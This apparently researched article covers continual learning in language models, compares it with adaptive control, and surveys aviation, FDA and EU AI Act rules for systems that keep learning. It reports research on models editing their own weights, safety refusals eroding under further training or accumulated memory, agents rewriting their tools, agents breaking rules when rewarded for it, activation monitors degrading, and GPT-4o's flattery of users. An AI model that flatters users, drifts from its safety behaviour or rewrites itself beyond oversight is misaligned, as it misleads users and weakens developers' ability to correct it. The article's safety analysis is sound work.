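On 27 October 2026, Google Research published a method that gives a language model a scheduled "sleep" phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in short-term components while in use. During sleep it stops taking input, activates dormant parameters and trains them to hold that information, so new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then trains on examples it has generated. When the model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell.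 Google has not put the method into a product, and people still set the training rules.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights directly edited some of them after seeing graded answers to practice maths problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported for this protocol. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve each edited model.

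Some people doubt that a model needs to update its weights to learn from live feedback. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the view that a model able to hold six months of work in its context, the text it can consult while answering, would not need to change its weights. The two approaches may also complement each other. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updates to an agent's context with updates to its weights, and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

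### Whether safety training survives

Later training changes the same weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) therefore treats the loss of safe behaviour after further training as catastrophic forgetting. It defines a model as safe if it gives the intended response to every prompt in a chosen set, and notes that training on harmless new data can be enough to make a model unsafe by this definition.

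*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that just 10 adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training and that ordinary instruction datasets also weaken it. *SafeAnchor* (2026) covers models that go through successive rounds of specialised training. Its survey of existing defences found that all of them dealt with a single round, so they did not address safety erosion that builds up over many rounds.

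One remedy is *replay*, which mixes safety examples into each new round of training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested it on public models over successive rounds. Feedback from programmers contains almost no information about how to answer a request for a weapon, so nothing in that data keeps the model's behaviour on such requests in place. In control terms, replay supplies the missing excitation, but only for the kinds of request its designers included.

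An agent can lose its safe behaviour even when its weights are frozen, because its stored memories affect how it responds, as they do in robots that adapt through memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent that distils strategies from past tasks and consults them later. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model, the agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 per cent after it had accumulated memory, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The paper also found that specific incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such changes without gradual decay.

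*SEABench* (2026) tests for a related failure, in which an agent rewrites its own tools or instructions after one task and the change causes harm in another. For example, an agent might write itself a new skill while solving a mathematics problem and later apply it when creating a calendar invitation. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) put initially well-behaved agents in test environments that rewarded breaking the rules. Their good behaviour eroded quickly, and current reinforcement-learning methods for alignment gave only limited protection. Such environments show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use, where breaking a rule may bring no reward. The Oxford article points out that stored memory is easier to repair than weights, because someone can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

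Updates can also degrade a model's monitors, which are small classifiers that some developers train to recognise harmful requests or deception from the model's internal signals. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four kinds of monitor on two models, keeping the monitors fixed while updating the models in 12 ways. The researchers could predict the monitors' degradation before testing the updated model. A developer could use such a prediction to decide which monitors to retrain before a release.

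### How far the comparison with adaptive control holds

A biased reward that acts on every update resembles the persistent error behind parameter drift, and the resemblance is closer in Composer's case than in OpenAI's. Let s be how flattering a model is. Suppose users' ratings add s to the reward and the main signal subtracts cs²/2, where c is the main signal's strength. Training then settles at s = 1/c, so halving c doubles the flattery but keeps it finite, much as leakage holds an adaptive gain at a balance point. OpenAI's explanation, a weakened main signal, describes a shift of this kind. If c is zero, s grows for as long as training continues. Composer's clarifying questions were closer to this second case, since the incentive to avoid edits never reversed.

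The cause of the drift also differs. In the Rohrs example, a disturbance that averages zero still produces drift because the adaptation law squares it. Random noise in users' ratings mostly averages out in a policy gradient, so steady movement in one direction requires a bias. More worryingly, in both cases the measured performance looks good while the problem builds. The drifting controller's error was smallest just before the controller became unstable, and users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the new model.

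Updating a model faster than anyone can evaluate it is like setting a high adaptation gain, but stability depends on the total correction made before its effects become visible. OpenAI took two days after the full release to recognise its model's sycophancy, which is about ten of Cursor's five-hour update cycles. If each update corrects a fixed fraction of the error observed ten updates earlier, the corrections overshoot by more each time once that fraction exceeds about 15 per cent. With no delay, the limit would be 200 per cent. Updating half as often with corrections twice as large would leave the system almost as close to instability. This calculation assumes that someone eventually measures the error. If nobody does, as with sycophancy in OpenAI's tests before the release, even the slowest updates can move the model in the wrong direction.

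Developers have no reference model whose output they could subtract from a language model's actual output. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, but it is a document and produces no output for this comparison. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) comes closer by using a fixed reference set to monitor a model as it adapts to successive users.

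Developers can also compare one version with the next. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining, or passing the request to a person. The measure detects changes but does not show whether they are improvements. It would also have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it counts flattering and frank answers as the same type of outcome. The measure's designers recommend scoring the content of answers as well.

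Comparing only consecutive versions can also miss small changes that add up. If every update may change 1 per cent of outcomes, 100 updates could change all of them, which would take about three weeks at one update every five hours. Random variation can also hide the individual steps. Suppose a model's refusal rate on 1,000 harmful requests falls from 95 to 85 per cent over 20 updates. Each step averages half a percentage point, while chance alone makes the difference between two test runs vary by about one to one and a half points. Comparing the latest version with the original would easily reveal the fall.

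In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers measured this noise and then tested whether their method could detect changes of known strength. They trained two models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The models changed mainly in particular aspects of their behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed the change.

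These models have no equivalent of a stability proof either. The Lyapunov argument needs equations of a known form, but a language model's "plant" consists of its users, whose habits change in response to the model. The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from the tested version and re-evaluating it when it moves too far, but adds that the theory for doing so is not yet mature.

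The nearest equivalent to a stability margin is the *safety basin*. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes it as a region of parameter settings where a model stays safe, with safety collapsing suddenly at the boundary. If this description is right, a model can pass every safety test while close to the boundary, much as the gains in the first Rohrs run looked safe until the signals diverged. Engineers can calculate a gain margin, but nobody can yet use the size of a safety basin to calculate how many updates a model can safely undergo.

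### The case for frequent updates

Frequent updates correct some errors sooner. A fix that is ready at a random moment waits two and a half hours on average if releases are five hours apart, and about a month if they are two months apart. Each update can also contain fewer changes, which makes it easier to find the change that caused a fault. Frequent updates also keep the training data close to the current model's behaviour, which Jackson and colleagues say reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still improves the reward.

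However, OpenAI needed only a saved earlier version to withdraw its faulty model, and any developer can keep one without updating frequently. Frequent updates are more useful when no earlier version is good enough, for instance because users have started doing something new. They can also make withdrawal more disruptive, because a developer who discovers that a model has been gradually getting worse for three weeks may have to go back a hundred versions and lose the improvements made since.

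Cursor's schedule also depends on quick feedback, and most users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and to hear from the user only every few hours or less often. They expect this feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. But if it arrives a day late and Cursor still releases a version every five hours, it will apply to a model four or five versions old.

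## What regulators allow when a system keeps learning

Cursor can release a new version of its model every five hours because no outside body has to approve it first. The maker of an aircraft or a medical device needs a regulator's approval, which is based on tests of one version. If the system then changes itself, the version that was tested is no longer the one in use.

### Learned and learning AI in aviation

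The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) classifies AI by whether it changes in operation. *Learned AI* stays fixed in use because the designer trains and tests it before installing it, while *learning AI* keeps changing in the operating environment.

A maker can put each new version of learned AI, which doesn't change in use, through safety assurance to show that its risks are acceptable. Learning AI, which keeps changing in use, produces versions faster than anyone can test them, so the FAA expects assurance would have to "address the learning itself". Control engineers face the same problem with adaptive laws, since the first Rohrs run diverged while both gains still looked safe.

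The FAA gives AI that keeps learning in operation a lower priority and expects it to remain a research topic for more than three years. It suggests that approval might eventually require active monitoring or recurrent certification. Existing rules do not forbid such systems. They require only that equipment performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptably contained, and the FAA agrees on the criteria for novel systems project by project. But an applicant with a learning system would have to develop a way to show that it meets those criteria.

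The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also leaves online learning out of its guidance. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on AI, covers only models that are frozen at approval. The applicant must define the system's operating conditions, including the range of each operating parameter, and show that the model works within them. This is fixed robust design for a stated set of plants. EASA also wants the definition to reflect how the parameters depend on one another, so that the set excludes combinations that never occur. Kharitonov's theorem cannot exclude them.

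EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, are based on the guidance's second issue. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the resulting proposal, NPA 2025-07, as the first step of the rulemaking. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight, and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

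A draft third issue of the concept paper includes reinforcement learning and operations in which no human may be present. A designer can train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so including the method does not imply that a system may keep learning in flight. EASA (2026) does not mention learning in operation in its announcement of the draft.

The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are meanwhile writing a standard for building such systems. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first issue limited to supervised learning that ends before deployment, with the prevention of online learning as one of its safeguards. The two bodies treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which does not allow for a model that changes. The first ballot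 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and mid-2027 for a report on reinforcement learning.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Strategy document, first version | Deferred to research |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published guidance, March 2024 | Excluded |
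| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Not permitted by the guidance it builds on |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft, comments closed 12 August 2026 | No permission announced |
| SAE International and EUROCAE standard | Draft | Excluded |

None of these texts is binding law. They also limit how much an aircraft may depend on a model that has stopped learning. Aviation engineers rate equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. The SAE and EUROCAE draft covers nothing above level C, and EASA will initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B. A network with full authority over an airliner's control surfaces would normally be level A, so neither framework provides for one, even with frozen weights.

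The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which it describes as a fixed algorithm under the designer's direct control, from learning AI, which adapts in operation. The neural network on NASA's F-15 was clearly learning AI. A frozen policy with a memory, such as those that help walking robots adapt, fits both descriptions. It would probably count as learned AI, because the version in service is the version the maker tested. The tests would have to cover sequences of events, though, because the policy's commands depend on past measurements as well as the current one.

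### Approving the changes in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for machine learning, and in December 2022 Congress wrote it into law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker may submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission.

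In guidance that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends three parts for the plan:

- A *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends. It also states whether the software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same change or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients.
- A *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria and release the update.
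- An *impact assessment* compares the device with and without each change, and considers the risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The assessment of combined changes addresses the kind of failure that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The guidance also allows automatic changes, so the FDA does not in principle rule out devices that learn during use. But the maker must still describe every kind of change beforehand and show how the protocol will test it, which is hard for a device that updates itself continuously.

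One device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. It shows the user how to move the probe and checks whether the image is good enough. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software it highlighted the device's use of a predetermined change control plan. In the main study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. Specialists judged nearly 99 per cent of the scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber.

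Four possible changes to a device like this show how the rules work. They are illustrations, not the contents of the authorised plan.

- The maker retrains the model on more scans from the same type of probe. A plan can include this, so the maker tests the new version, records the result and releases it if it passes.
- The maker adds support for another company's probe that produces the same kind of image. A plan can include this too. If it doesn't, the maker has to assess the change under the ordinary rules and may need a new submission.
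- The software begins to diagnose heart failure from the images. This is a new intended use and needs a new submission.
- A retrained version fails its test, and the maker wants to lower the pass mark. This changes the plan itself, so it would generally need a new submission.

The retraining case depends on how the maker sets the pass mark. Suppose the original version gives usable images for 90 per cent of patients, and the plan allows a new version only if a test shows with 95 per cent confidence that the new version's true rate is above 85 per cent. By the usual approximation, at least 213 of 240 patients (88.75 per cent) must then have usable images. With 1,000 patients, 86.8 per cent would be enough. With a bigger test, the maker can release a version with a somewhat lower measured rate, because chance affects the result less.

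Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass the test by chance. A version whose true rate is only 85 per cent passes the test on 240 patients about 6 per cent of the time. If the maker trains 20 such versions and tests each on a new group of patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 70 per cent. A plan therefore has to limit retries or raise the pass mark with each one, and the FDA's reviewers have to check the protocol for this. Under the guidance, the maker must record a failed test and may not release that version.

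The law also limits gradual decline from one generation of devices to the next. Many makers obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes made under the plan.

In control terms, a planned change such as support for a particular new probe resembles an entry in a gain schedule, because the maker and the regulator know in advance what will change and when. Retraining is closer to auto-tuning with limits on the result, because nobody knows the new weights when the FDA authorises the plan. Projection would need a safe region for those weights, and no one can define one for a large network. The plan therefore limits measured performance, which protects patients only as well as the test data represent them.

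### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many industries and applies its main duties to uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Its definition of AI explicitly includes systems that adapt after deployment.

Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops that remain. For example, a recruitment system might learn from the performance of the people an employer hires. If it wrongly gives low scores to graduates of one college, the employer stops hiring them and gets no later data that could correct the scores. Cursor's Tab model similarly gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show.

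Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

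The Act thus permits bounded adaptation more openly than any of the aviation texts, but its bounds are weaker than the FDA's. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes beforehand. The Act also doesn't specify how large a predetermined change may be or which tests it must pass. A provider with a vague plan could claim that almost any later change was part of it, and the authorities would have to contest this after the system was in use.

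These clauses do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts.

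Aircraft are regulated separately. Under the Act, the EU must take the technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Those requirements include Article 15, which has a clause on feedback loops, but not the exemption for predetermined changes, which is in a different part of the Act. An aircraft maker therefore cannot rely on that exemption to update a model without going back to the aviation authority.

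### When conditions change after approval

A frozen system stays wrong when conditions change. If a model that recognises runways meets new markings or lighting, it cannot adjust, though one that kept learning might. The FAA says the developer must consider, before approval, the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the maker and the FAA deal with it through the programme that monitors the safety of all aircraft in service. The maker can also retrain the model on data from operations and submit the new version. The FAA acknowledges that the need to assure each update limits how often this can happen, and it wants methods that match the assurance effort to the size of the revision. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance and *data drift*, a change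 in the inputs a model receives, after deployment.

This works best for changes that affect a whole fleet. Suppose a landing aid makes an error on 1 per cent of landings, and new runway lighting raises the rate to 2 per cent. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each landing five times a day, would show about 40 errors in four days instead of the expected 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the change affects only one aircraft, for example because its camera has aged, collecting the same evidence takes 400 days. Either way, monitoring also requires a way to detect errors, usually another sensor or a person who checks the result.

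An approval process can't help with sudden damage, such as the jammed tail that NASA simulated on the F-15, because it can't respond within seconds. A system whose learning is frozen has to survive such a failure with the stability margins its designers gave it, or hand over to another controller.

Regulators accept this loss because they consider the alternative worse. The FAA warns that a learning system may pick up inaccurate information and "adapt in a manner that degrades performance", which would weaken the safety case behind its approval. A frozen model also behaves the same on every aircraft. If it fails on one, investigators can run the same version on the ground with the recorded inputs, find the fault and correct the whole fleet. After a few months of learning in service, each aircraft would have its own version, and a fault found on one might not exist on another.

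The FAA is studying a possible compromise called *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor checks the main system's output and a backup system takes over if the output passes a set limit. Its research plan covers only learned AI so far, but in principle the same arrangement could constrain a learning system, as Rohrs and colleagues suggested in 1985. The FAA asks why the backup should not be the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. The scalar example suggests an answer, because the single gain that was safe for every plant was less accurate on the easier ones. A maker could use a similarly cautious controller as the backup and let the main system provide the extra accuracy. To get approval, the maker would have to show that the monitor always switches in time for the backup to recover the aircraft.
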